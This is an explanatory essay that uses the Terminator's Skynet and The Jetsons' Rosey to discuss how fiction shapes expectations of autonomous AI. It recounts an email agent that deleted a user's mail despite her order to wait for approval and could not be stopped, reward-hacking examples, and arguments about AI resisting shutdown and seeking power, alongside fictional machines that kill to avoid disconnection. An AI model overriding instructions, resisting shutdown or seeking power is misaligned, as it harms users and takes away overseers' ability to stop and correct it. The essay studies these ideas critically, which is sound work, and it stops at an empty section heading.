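# Skynet and the robot maid: how fiction shapes what people expect of autonomous AI

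## What are Skynet and the robot maid, and what is agentic risk?

Skynet and the robot maid are fictional machines that people often mention when they talk about artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on its own. Skynet is the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, which attacks humanity after the United States puts it in charge of the country's defence. People also use the name for any AI that escapes human control. The robot maid is a household robot that serves and obeys a family, and the most famous one is Rosey, from the American cartoon series *The Jetsons*. *Why seeing robots in pop culture is important*, an article from Arizona State University's ASU News, suggests that the first robot many baby boomers came across may have been the Jetsons' maid, while for millennials it may have been the red-eyed Terminator.

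Skynet and the robot maid stand for opposite ideas of what happens when people give a machine a job and stop watching every step. Companies now sell AI systems that write software and sort email with little supervision, so people can apply both ideas to real products.

### Skynet in the films of 1984 and 1991

Skynet never appears on screen in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984). The audience hears about it from Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, when the survivors of a nuclear war are fighting Skynet's machines. Skynet has sent a Terminator, a killing machine that looks like a man, back in time to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John Connor, the future leader of the human resistance. Reese has followed to protect her. He explains that the war began with computers that a company called Cyberdyne Systems built for the American defence network. In the dialogue that the pseudonymous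 essayist skluug quotes, they were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". The network then reached a new order of intelligence, saw all people as a threat, including those on the side it was defending, and "decided our fate in a microsecond: extermination".

The first film has little more on the subject, and Reese mentions no attempt to switch the network off. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a Terminator describes such an attempt. The resistance has reprogrammed it and sent it back to guard John as a boy. By its account, Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers. The air force fits them to its stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and replaces people in making strategic defence decisions. Skynet learns at a "geometric" rate and becomes self-aware at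 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting the counterattack to destroy its enemies in the United States, and the war kills three billion people.

The plot differs from what most people probably remember. People hand Skynet its first powers in stages, for reasons that look sensible at the time. The crewless bombers work well, so the next step seems safe. Skynet is a network rather than a robot, and the Terminator played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, a metal skeleton under skin, is one of its weapons. Skynet has no face until *Terminator Salvation* (2009), in which Helena Bonham Carter plays it on a monitor. Other sequels change the story again. In the 2003 film, Skynet spreads through the internet disguised as a virus. In the 2015 film, it is about to launch as an operating system that links people's devices.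 In the 2019 film, it no longer exists, and a different military AI, Legion, has taken its place.

### Rosey, and the type she belongs to

*The Jetsons* began on American television on 23 September 1962 and ran for one season of 24 episodes, with more episodes following in the 1980s. Smithsonian magazine's *50 Years of the Jetsons* (2012) ranks it as "the single most important piece of 20th century futurism". The show is set in 2062, with futuristic technology, but George goes out to work and Jane keeps house. Burrell (2021), in *Race, Class, and Rosey the Robot*, describes the Jetsons as a middle-class patriarchal family in the tradition of *Leave It to Beaver*, a domestic comedy of the late 1950s.

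Rosey arrives in the first episode of *The Jetsons*. Housework in 2062 mostly means pressing buttons, but there are too many buttons and the appliances keep breaking down, so Jane wants a robot maid. According to the plot summary in the Jetsons Fandom wiki's *Rosey the Robot (episode)*, George can't afford one, but Jane goes to look at rental models anyway. *Robotic Slaves and Where to Find Them*, Owens's essay on servitude in the series, describes how the salesman dismisses Rosey as an old demonstrator model with a lot of mileage and spells out, letter by letter, that she is homely. Rosey retorts, "I may be homely, buster, but I'm also S-M-A-R-T, Smart!" Jane likes her eagerness and cheek and takes her home, and the family keeps her.

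Rosey, the model servant of American television, talks back within minutes of her first appearance. She is still obedient in the sense that the family decides what needs doing and she does it.

Rosey from *The Jetsons* is the best-known example of the robot maid, a type of character. Smithsonian magazine's *Recapping 'The Jetsons'* uses "robot maid" and "robot butler" for the same old dream of a humanoid helper that mixes naturally with the family, speaks, and understands commands. The article lists this helper with the jetpack and the meal in a pill among the futures that never came, and calls the Roomba, a disc that vacuums the floor, a poor substitute. Both the willing servant and the rebel had appeared in fiction long before *The Jetsons* first aired in 1962.

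People use "Skynet" and "Rosey" as shorthand, but each name comes from a story that also contains a different kind of machine. Smithsonian magazine's *The Episode Where George Jetson Rages Against the Machine* describes Uniblab, a robot in *The Jetsons* that plays cards with George while secretly recording him. The hero of *Terminator 2* is a machine that must do what John tells it, and he tells it to stop killing people.

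### Agents, autonomy and control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, not only by answering questions. Someone with an overflowing inbox could paste a few emails into a chatbot, ask which ones look safe to delete, and then delete those themselves. An agent with access to the mailbox would open the messages, sort them, delete some, check what is left and carry on until the inbox is clear.

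Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. It depends at least as much on how the system is set up as on how clever the software is. The same agent can draft a list of deletions and wait for approval, or delete immediately and report in the evening.

Control is people's ability to direct a system, see what it is doing, and stop or correct it. Giving a system more autonomy does not have to reduce that control. A person can leave an agent alone all afternoon and remain in control, provided that the agent keeps following its instructions and the off switch works.

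In February 2026 both provisos failed for Summer Yue, who works at Meta on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yue had been trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent, on her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This went well for weeks on a small, low-stakes test inbox. Then Yue connected the agent to her main inbox, and it deleted more than 200 emails without asking. She could not stop it from her phone. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote, in a post that drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

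The likely cause was context compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a long job fills that window, the agent's software compresses the earlier material so that the work can continue. As Windows Central explains in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's main inbox was probably big enough to trigger compaction, which removed the order to wait for approval but kept the goal of tidying the inbox. Compaction may not fully explain what happened, because Yue had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's configuration files beforehand and acknowledged that she might have missed one.

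Everything known about the episode comes from Yue's own posts, and the retellings differ. *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records only an attempt to delete her mail. Yue's description of watching the agent "speedrun deleting" the inbox fits better with the version in which it did delete mail. Either way, the case is useful because it is so ordinary. The agent was doing a chore, nobody attacked Yue, and the software had no grudge against her.

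### Agentic risk and its neighbours

Agentic risk is the risk of harm from actions an AI system chooses in pursuit of a goal, as distinct from deliberate misuse by a person. "Chooses" here means that the system, not a person, selected the action from those available, and doesn't imply consciousness. The size of the risk depends on what the agent has permission to do, how many steps it takes before anyone checks, and whether someone can undo the result. An agent that can only label emails can do little damage. One that can permanently delete them can do more, and one with access to a bank account or a weapon can do more still.

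The same inbox can illustrate other problems with AI. If a jealous colleague gets hold of Yue's password and orders an agent to wipe her mail, that is misuse, because a person intended the harm and used the agent to do it. If a bug in the mail program corrupts the archive overnight, that is a simple malfunction, because no system was pursuing a goal. If a filter keeps pushing job applications from people with foreign-sounding names to the bottom of the pile, that is a biased decision. The filter may work exactly as designed and take no further action, yet still treat people unfairly thousands of times a day.

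These categories can overlap. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and an agent follows them against its owner's interests, the harm is both misuse and a failure of control. Yue's case also falls between categories. An incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classes it as a malfunction in an entry titled *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The entry's summary is AI-generated and is not an official OECD view, but the label is reasonable because the loss of the instruction was a fault. However, the label does not explain how the damage happened. Unlike a crashed program, which stops or produces garbage, the agent kept deleting emails competently, in pursuit of a goal that no longer included the condition its owner cared about most.

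The distinction matters because these risks call for different measures. Passwords and criminal law help against the jealous colleague, and testing on past cases can expose a biased filter. The natural measures against agentic risk are narrower permissions, approval before irreversible steps, and a stop command that works from a phone.

### The two images side by side

In these terms, Skynet and the robot maid are both agents with a good deal of autonomy. The Jetsons don't approve each dish that Rosey washes, and a maid is appealing because they don't have to. The difference is in how much control people keep. The Jetsons can give Rosey an order and expect her to follow it, while Skynet's operators discover that they have lost control only when they try to exercise it.

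| | Skynet (1984 and 1991 films) | Robot maid (Rosey as the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goals come from | The military assigns defence; Skynet then puts its own survival first | The family, through requests and household routine |
| Body | None of its own; it acts through missiles and, later, killing machines | One humanlike body that moves about the home |
| Scale | The whole world | One household |
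| Source of danger | The system's own decisions, backed by nuclear weapons | Very little; at worst wear, breakdown and comic mishap |
| Who is in charge | The military, until it tries to switch Skynet off | The family |

Yue's agent fits neither column well. Its goal came from its owner, as a maid's would. It had no body and worked only on one person's mail. Yet for some minutes Yue was not in charge of it, and like the operators in *Terminator 2*, she learned this by trying to stop it.

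Someone who knew AI only through one column of the table might therefore expect the wrong things from a real agent. Many commentators assume that this happens and that Skynet causes most of the harm. Reason magazine's review *The Terminator* says the popular idea of murderous machines "makes people more freaked out about artificial intelligence than they should be". The evidence in the review is thin. It cites Schwarzenegger, who believes that Cameron "predicted the future", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who complained in December 2023 that every early article about the company carried the same Terminator photo. The first remark is an actor's opinion and the second describes picture editors' choices, so neither is evidence of what readers came to believe.

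The claim holds only if people carry the image in their heads, got it from fiction, directly or at second hand, and judge real systems differently because of it. Any of these conditions could fail. A person may say "Skynet" for want of a better word, about a worry that came from the news or from their job. Someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy films with machine villains. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State, makes a more modest case for robot stories in ASU News. He says they give everybody "a shared vocabulary", so that people without a doctorate in AI can join the conversation. But a vocabulary can spread without changing anyone's mind, so it remains an open question whether images like Skynet and the robot maid change what people believe about AI or mostly supply words and pictures for beliefs formed in other ways.

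## How did the obedient machine and the rebellious machine become standard stories?

The word "robot" and the story of the robot revolt come from the same play, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in Czech in 1920 and published in English in 1923. The word derives from "robota", which the World Economic Forum (2018) translates as "forced labour" or "serf". In the play, the robots who serve are the same ones who rebel, but over the next six decades writers and film-makers mostly portrayed servants and rebels separately.

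### Servant and rebel in one play

In Čapek's play, a company on a remote island manufactures robots from artificial living matter rather than metal. They look so human that a visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes the robot typist of the general manager, Harry Domin, for a girl and then mistakes the human managers for robots. She has come to campaign for the robots' freedom, but the managers talk about price. A robot costs 150 dollars with its clothes, runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour and replaces two and a half workmen. Its designer left out everything a worker doesn't need, such as happiness and playing the piano. The company also makes female models, because customers are used to women as servants, saleswomen and stenographers. Domin promises a world without poverty in which nobody has to work.

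Ten years later, workers in America have risen against the robots and smashed them, people have armed the robots against the workers, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders, so the play's first great massacre is an act of obedience. Women have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on production, but shareholders, governments and manufacturers all want more robots.

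The robots revolt only after this. Radius, a robot who runs the library, tells Helena that he wants no master and would like to be master over people. A robot organisation in Le Havre orders robots everywhere to kill all human beings, preserve the factories and railways, and then go back to work. The robots spare one man, the company's builder, because he is a worker too.

The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots at Helena's request to make them more human, and he thinks this explains everything. He also blames Europe for teaching robots to fight. The builder blames the pursuit of profit. The managers say the standard robot is highly intelligent but has no will of its own. If so, intelligence alone did not start the revolt. But even standard robots occasionally throw down their tools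 and gnash their teeth. The managers call this a breakdown and send the robot to be crushed, but Helena suspects it is a struggle for freedom.

Audiences remembered Čapek's play *R.U.R.* for its robots, though he did not think it was about them. When critics, including George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, discussed the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's web page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

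### The servant, from Televox to Rosey

The mechanical servant is far older than the word "robot". In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BC, the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who can think, speak and help him in his forge. In *The automaton chronicles*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2018) argue that humanlike machines in classical stories mostly stood for simple hopes, such as a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires.

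In the 1920s Westinghouse, an American electrical manufacturer, claimed to have built such a servant. It ran a press campaign for Herbert Televox, a crudely assembled robot that could more or less answer the telephone. Televox communicated in buzzes and could eventually turn on a fan or vacuum the floor. A person could do most of these tasks faster, but Televox put the household robot in the newspapers more than thirty years before *The Jetsons*.

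Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, gave the servant a reason to obey. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist creates a living being that escapes and kills his family and friends. Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that artificial creations will turn on the people who made them. As Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) recount in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, he worried about the habit of treating such creations as monsters, and introduced the Three Laws of Robotics in response. In order of priority, they are:

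1. A robot may not injure a person, or allow a person to come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's plots depend on gaps in these laws, which look like a complete design for a safe servant. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The selenium pool is dangerous to the robot. Its makers have strengthened the Third Law because the model is expensive, and the engineer who sent it gave the order casually, which weakens the Second. At a certain distance from the pool the two laws balance, so the robot keeps circling it. One engineer finally walks into danger on purpose, and the First Law makes the robot rescue him. Otherwise the robot would have let both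 men die, even though it followed its laws throughout.

Dihal makes the same point in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" The Laws still changed what writers could take for granted. In Čapek's play, robots obey because they have no will, and they stop obeying when someone alters the recipe. In Asimov's stories, engineers build obedience in and place it above the robot's own survival. Robby, the robot in the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), makes dresses and bourbon on request and short-circuits when its owner orders it to shoot a man.

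When Rosey appeared in a half-hour television comedy in 1962, viewers did not need to be told why a robot would do the housework and leave the family unharmed, because they had seen obedient robots before. Nor did they need an explanation for C-3PO, the fussy translator in *Star Wars* (1977), who complains constantly but goes where people send him.

### The rebel, from HAL to Skynet

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is the best-known rebel before Skynet, but it has the manners of a butler. It runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter, plays chess with the crew and speaks in a soft, helpful voice. When HAL reports a fault that the two waking astronauts can't find, they discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let the other back into the ship. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL kills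 because its orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew conflict with its duty to report accurately. This is much like an Asimov plot about conflicting instructions, except that HAL has no First Law forbidding it to harm people.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer command of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere. The computer, Colossus, discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles. Colossus finally announces that it will rule the world and prevent war. It is still pursuing its assignment, which was to prevent war, but it has taken away everyone's power to decide how.

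In *WarGames* (1983) the military has a different reason for giving a computer control of its missiles. Too many officers refuse to turn their launch keys during a drill, so their superiors replace them with a computer that will do as it is told. A teenager breaks into the system and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer, without any malice, keeps playing with real missiles and searches for their launch codes. It then plays noughts and crosses against itself, works through simulated wars, concludes that nobody can win, and stops.

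By 1984, Cameron's audience could already have seen a computer kill to avoid disconnection, a defence computer seize power, and another nearly start a nuclear war by accident. *The Terminator* added the wish to exterminate everyone, which brought the story back to the handbill from Le Havre. The World Economic Forum says *R.U.R.* obviously influenced later stories of robot uprisings, including the *Terminator* films. The resemblance is close, but it doesn't prove that Cameron had read Čapek, and the three computer films are much more closely related to his film.

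Cave and Dihal think rebellion is the most potent fear about AI, and storytellers revive it whenever technology changes. They link HAL to the space race and Skynet to the rise of the internet. The second link is a little early, since Skynet first appeared in 1984, when most people had never heard of the internet. Nuclear command systems fit the dates better and explain why the machine in these films needs no body to be dangerous.

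The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) points out that film and television need bodies, and that the easiest way to put an intelligent machine into a human drama is to give it a human form. *The Terminator* has both a bodiless machine and one in human form. Skynet wages its war off screen while an actor plays the robot that does the chasing, which may be why people remember the film for a robot.

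### Four hopes, each with its own fear

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works. They identified four basic hopes for AI and matched each to a fear, rather than treating the servant and the rebel as opposites.

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
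| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people |

Control connects the two sides of each row. A machine that does all the work is a blessing as long as people can choose what they still want to do themselves, and a threat once they have no say. The Royal Society describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

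The robot maid belongs under ease and Skynet under uprising, so they are in different rows. The fear that matches the maid is obsolescence, in which people with nothing to do have no purpose or no wages. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) had already turned perfectly helpful robots into that kind of nightmare. Skynet is matched with the hope of dominance, because the American military in the *Terminator* films builds it to be stronger than its enemies. The machine then uses that strength against everyone.

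*R.U.R.* tells two stories about robots, each of which begins with a hope and ends with a fear. Domin sells robots with the promise of a life of ease, but they make people superfluous. Governments buy robots to dominate their enemies, and the robots rise up. Someone who compares Rosey with Skynet is comparing the hope from the first story with the fear from the second, and overlooks the unemployed workers and the generals.

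A scheme like this identifies themes, but it can't show how many stories use each one or how audiences interpreted them. Other researchers could also have divided the themes differently. Rosey, for instance, also provides company and affection, which would put her partly under gratification.

### Does a useful machine have to be able to refuse?

Dihal explains why hope turns so easily into fear. People want machines to do things that now take a human mind, so they imagine machines with humanlike qualities, including intellect and agency. In the summary of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal argues that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes would also let it choose not to fulfil them. The imagined machine is therefore unpredictable from the start. Cave and Dihal describe the underlying wish as one for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

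In *R.U.R.*, Dr Gall gives the robots pain nerves for industrial reasons, because a robot that feels nothing will put its hand into a machine and break its fingers. Ten years later Radius, one of the robots, flinches from a needle and trembles when Gall describes the mill that crushes faulty robots. Gall meant the nerves to protect company property, but they also gave the robots a reason to fear destruction.

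The argument applies to some machines more than others. A dishwasher relieves people of a tedious chore with a pump, a heater and a timer, and needs no humanlike qualities to do it. It can leak or stop halfway through a cycle, but it can't refuse, because nothing inside it represents an order to accept or reject. So machines can fulfill at least part of the hope for ease without the danger.

A robot vacuum has some autonomy, since it chooses a route, avoids the stairs and returns to its charger without anyone's approval. If it skips the bedroom, the owner may joke that it doesn't feel like working today, but it's more likely that a sensor has registered a dark rug as a drop. Being able to choose a route doesn't give the vacuum a reason to avoid work.

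Suppose a family buys a robot that can do any household job, and someone tells it to get the kitchen ready for Grandmother's visit. It has to understand speech, guess what "ready" means, decide whether the half-eaten cake is rubbish, and work out what to do when the parents disagree. If a four-year-old tells it to put the cat in the tumble dryer, it should refuse. To be a good servant, a general household robot therefore needs some ability to refuse, which Asimov's First Law includes.

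Dihal's argument is strong in this third case, but it doesn't show that the robot would revolt. A robot that can judge orders can also misjudge them, so it may throw away the cake or refuse a sensible request because it looks dangerous. To rebel, it would also need a goal of its own that outweighed the family's wishes, and skill at housework doesn't obviously give it one. Čapek's managers relied on this gap between ability and will when they sold robots with intelligence but no will. A theory of stories can't settle whether real AI systems could acquire such goals, which is an engineering question.

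A rebellious machine may have a case if it has a mind. In *Enslaved Minds* (2020), a chapter that reads *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* against the history of slave revolts, Dihal observes that giving machines muscle power raises none of the ethical questions that come with giving them minds. If Radius, a robot in *R.U.R.*, can suffer and wants to be free, Helena is right to object to the way the company treats him, and the uprising is partly a slave revolt. Skynet is much less sympathetic, although in the 1991 film it acts only after its operators try to shut it down. In a 2025 lecture, *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Baines argued that people still can't decide whether they want robots to be like them. The risk of wronging such robots is one good reason to hesitate.

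### Sorting 115 fictional machines

Literary scholars pick examples that suit their argument, and a list that runs from HAL to Skynet is bound to make rebellion look like the main tradition. Osawa and colleagues tried to be more systematic. They recruited six critics and a writer through the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, and collected 115 fictional AI systems from works published between 1912 and 2019. Fifty-five of the works came from Japan and 52 from the United States. Ninety-three first appeared as novels and only seven as films.

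Two experts scored each system on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 for features such as friendliness to people, consciousness, ability to learn, connection to a network and human shape. Their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Principal component analysis, which finds features that rise and fall together, reduced the scores to a few broad dimensions. The researchers named the two largest "intelligence" and "humanity". A separate clustering step grouped systems with similar scores into four types.

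| Type | Systems | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Human shape, fluent speech, consciousness | The robots in *I, Robot* |
| Buddy | 26 | A conscious vehicle or piece of equipment that works with people | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked, with wide abilities and less of a body | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | Narrow task, little language or learning | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

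Housework was the most common job for the human type, with 11 cases, so Rosey would fit this type. Osawa and colleagues also place the robots of *R.U.R.* here and discuss them as reflecting slavery and racial discrimination. HAL and Skynet both rebel but fall into different types, so the types don't separate obedient machines from rebellious ones. They differ mainly in the machine's characteristics and abilities, and a machine of almost any type can go wrong. The infrastructure type is the most recent. Its earliest example is a 1970 Japanese novel about an AI that runs on the telephone network, which helps explain why Skynet could hardly have appeared in Čapek's day.

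The two main dimensions capture only 43.3% of the variation in the scores, so they miss much of how these machines differ. The specialists also looked for variety, and where several systems resembled each other they kept the original. That is sensible for mapping the range of ideas, but it leaves out the imitations through which a story becomes standard. We therefore can't infer from the 46 human-type systems that two-fifths of all fictional AI looks human, let alone what most people have seen at the cinema.

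Surprisingly, Skynet's infrastructure type averaged 0.82 on friendliness to people, almost level with the human type at 0.84, while HAL's buddy type averaged 0.56. The differences between the types were not statistically significant, so the ranking may be an accident of the sample. But the scores don't support the idea that writers usually make the big networked machine the enemy. Most of the infrastructure machines in this collection are friendly, and Skynet is unusually hostile among them.

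## How well does the Skynet story describe the way an AI could become dangerous?

Skynet is unusually hostile even for a fictional AI, but its story could still describe a real danger. In *Terminator 2*, people give a computer network power over their weapons, the network learns faster than they expected, they try to shut it down, it treats all of humanity as a threat, and it attacks. The handover of power and the failed shutdown come close to what AI risk researchers argue, but the sudden awakening does not. Philosophers dispute whether self-protection would lead to extermination, and the war is in the story mainly because it is an action film.

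### Handing over power

Researchers, like the film's writers, expect people to hand over power because it pays. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the case for worrying about AI as six claims, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates before attacking one of the ideas behind them. According to Carlsmith, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
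2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that have the wrong goals but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, with large effects.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its future.

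The film's crewless bombers illustrate well how an attractive product creates incentives to keep using an AI. Their perfect flight record gives the buyers a strong reason to continue, but the buyers can't tell from it how the system will react when someone tries to switch it off.

*Terminator 2* is less reliable on how people would lose control, which it presents as an event tied to a specific date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The definition covers both systems that undermine controls and people who passively give control away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the subject describes the most dangerous scenario as one in which people lose control so gradually that they notice too late.

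*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper on what control means, adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This would happen, for example, if a country's banks, hospitals and power companies all came to rely on AI agents, and the agents began to disrupt each other in ways that nobody could untangle.

### Waking up at 2:14 a.m.

Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, but the researchers' arguments don't depend on any such moment. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which doesn't require consciousness. He also argues for what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

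The film also doesn't explain how a machine acquires a goal that its makers didn't intend. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding certain results, but those results may not match what the developers want. Thorstad mentions a program that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program practised opening chests with keys, and when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Training had given both programs slightly the wrong goal, without either becoming self-aware.

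Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophes, because the examples come from very simple systems and language models understand much more about what people mean. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chat about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long job. For weeks, Summer Yue's email agent followed her order to wait for approval, but then it deleted her mail without approval.

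Skynet's rapid learning is closer to the truth, since AI abilities have grown very fast. But so far that is mostly because companies keep training new models, not because a system already in use has taught itself overnight.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The main argument for the shutdown step is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. "Instrumental" means useful for something else, as money is. Omohundro (2008), an early statement of the argument, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. In *The Basic AI Drives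 in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew easily followed this logic, while adults at some lectures stood up and screamed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

Bostrom gave the idea its name and its standard definition. Some subgoals, he argues, would increase an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five, and a machine that only wants to calculate more digits of pi can illustrate them all:

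- **Self-preservation.** The machine can't calculate digits after someone has scrapped it.
- **Keeping its goal.** If its programmers gave it a different goal, it would stop calculating.
- **Better thinking.** Improved reasoning would help it find faster methods.
- **Better technology.** More efficient programs and chips produce more digits.
- **More resources.** It could use almost any amount of electricity and computing power.

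Bostrom attaches conditions to the list. Self-preservation matters only if the goal extends some way into the future, so the argument doesn't apply to a machine that only has to add two numbers and stop. Software that can copy itself may not depend on any particular computer. The drawbacks of acquiring extra resources may also outweigh the benefits, especially for an agent with rivals as strong as itself.

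In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically. They represented a goal as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, and defined the power of a position as its average value across many reward functions. They proved that, in a wide class of settings, the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards positions with more power.

To see why, suppose a machine can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the scores for all four outcomes are random, each has a one-in-four chance of being the highest. Switching off is therefore best for a quarter of all goals, and staying on is best for the other three-quarters. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be best for 99% of goals. Staying on is best more often because it gives the machine more outcomes to choose from, even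 though the machine has no survival instinct.

The weak point is the assumption that an AI's goals are random. Engineers choose what to train for, and they could train a system to give a high score to stopping when asked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of the philosopher's dog, which picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference doesn't determine how it responds to a command. An AI system could similarly want to finish its work and still stop when asked. The mathematics doesn't rule out such a system, although someone would still have to build it.

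### From self-protection to extermination

Skynet's operators are a threat to it because they are trying to shut it down, but it makes a leap when it judges everyone else on Earth to be a threat too. Bostrom's argument contains a similar leap. He writes that a machine whose only goal concerns pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, and adds in a footnote that human beings might be such threats and are certainly physical resources.

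Thorstad's main objection is that this argument conflates three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will seek power. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, that they will seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. Many goals would also be much harder to achieve after a catastrophe.

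In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow tests the idea with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Gallow finds that a rational agent, even one with random desires, is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. This bias is a reason for concern, but it is far from a plan to kill everyone.

Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. But the bank example works because Thorstad already has decent values that outweigh the money. Alignment researchers are trying to ensure that AI systems will have such values and keep them under pressure. Instrumental convergence therefore shows how a capable machine without those values could become dangerous to people without being hostile to them, but it doesn't show that such a machine is likely.

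Even a machine of that kind might not follow Skynet's plan, because a nuclear war would destroy the power stations and chip factories that a computer network needs and kill the people who repair them. Čapek's robots, by contrast, had orders to preserve the factories and railways.

### Threat, not hatred

The best-known defence of the comparison is an essay that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. In skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the writer admits to having no relevant expertise and offers an argument with two premises:

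1. People may eventually create AI that is more powerful than they are.
2. That AI may not share their goals.

skluug concludes from these two premises that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The same premises make *The Terminator* a plausible story.

In the rest of the essay, skluug responds to people who reject the comparison. The journalist Kelsey Piper dismissed the idea of robots with "a deep loathing for humanity", and the podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious AI a cartoon fear. But skluug points out that Skynet doesn't loathe anyone. According to the dialogue in both films, it attacks because it sees people as a threat to its survival, which makes the plot about instrumental convergence. The critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI character gives an angry speech comparing humanity to a plague.

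This account of the dialogue is accurate, and it refutes the objection about hatred. But the claim about instrumental convergence is only half right. In that theory, an AI tries to survive so that it can achieve some other goal. Skynet's job was to defend the United States, yet it saves itself by provoking a nuclear strike on the country, so it can't be surviving in order to do that job. Either Skynet has come to value survival for its own sake, or it has another goal that the film never mentions. HAL 9000, which skluug also cites, fits the theory better, because on skluug's reading HAL kills the astronauts to protect the mission.

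The two premises are also very broad. In Thorstad's example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea wouldn't share human goals either. The premises make a catastrophe conceivable, but they can't establish how likely it is or whether it would resemble the film. Whether the comparison is accurate is also a separate question from whether campaigners should use it.

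### Android soldiers and a war that people can win

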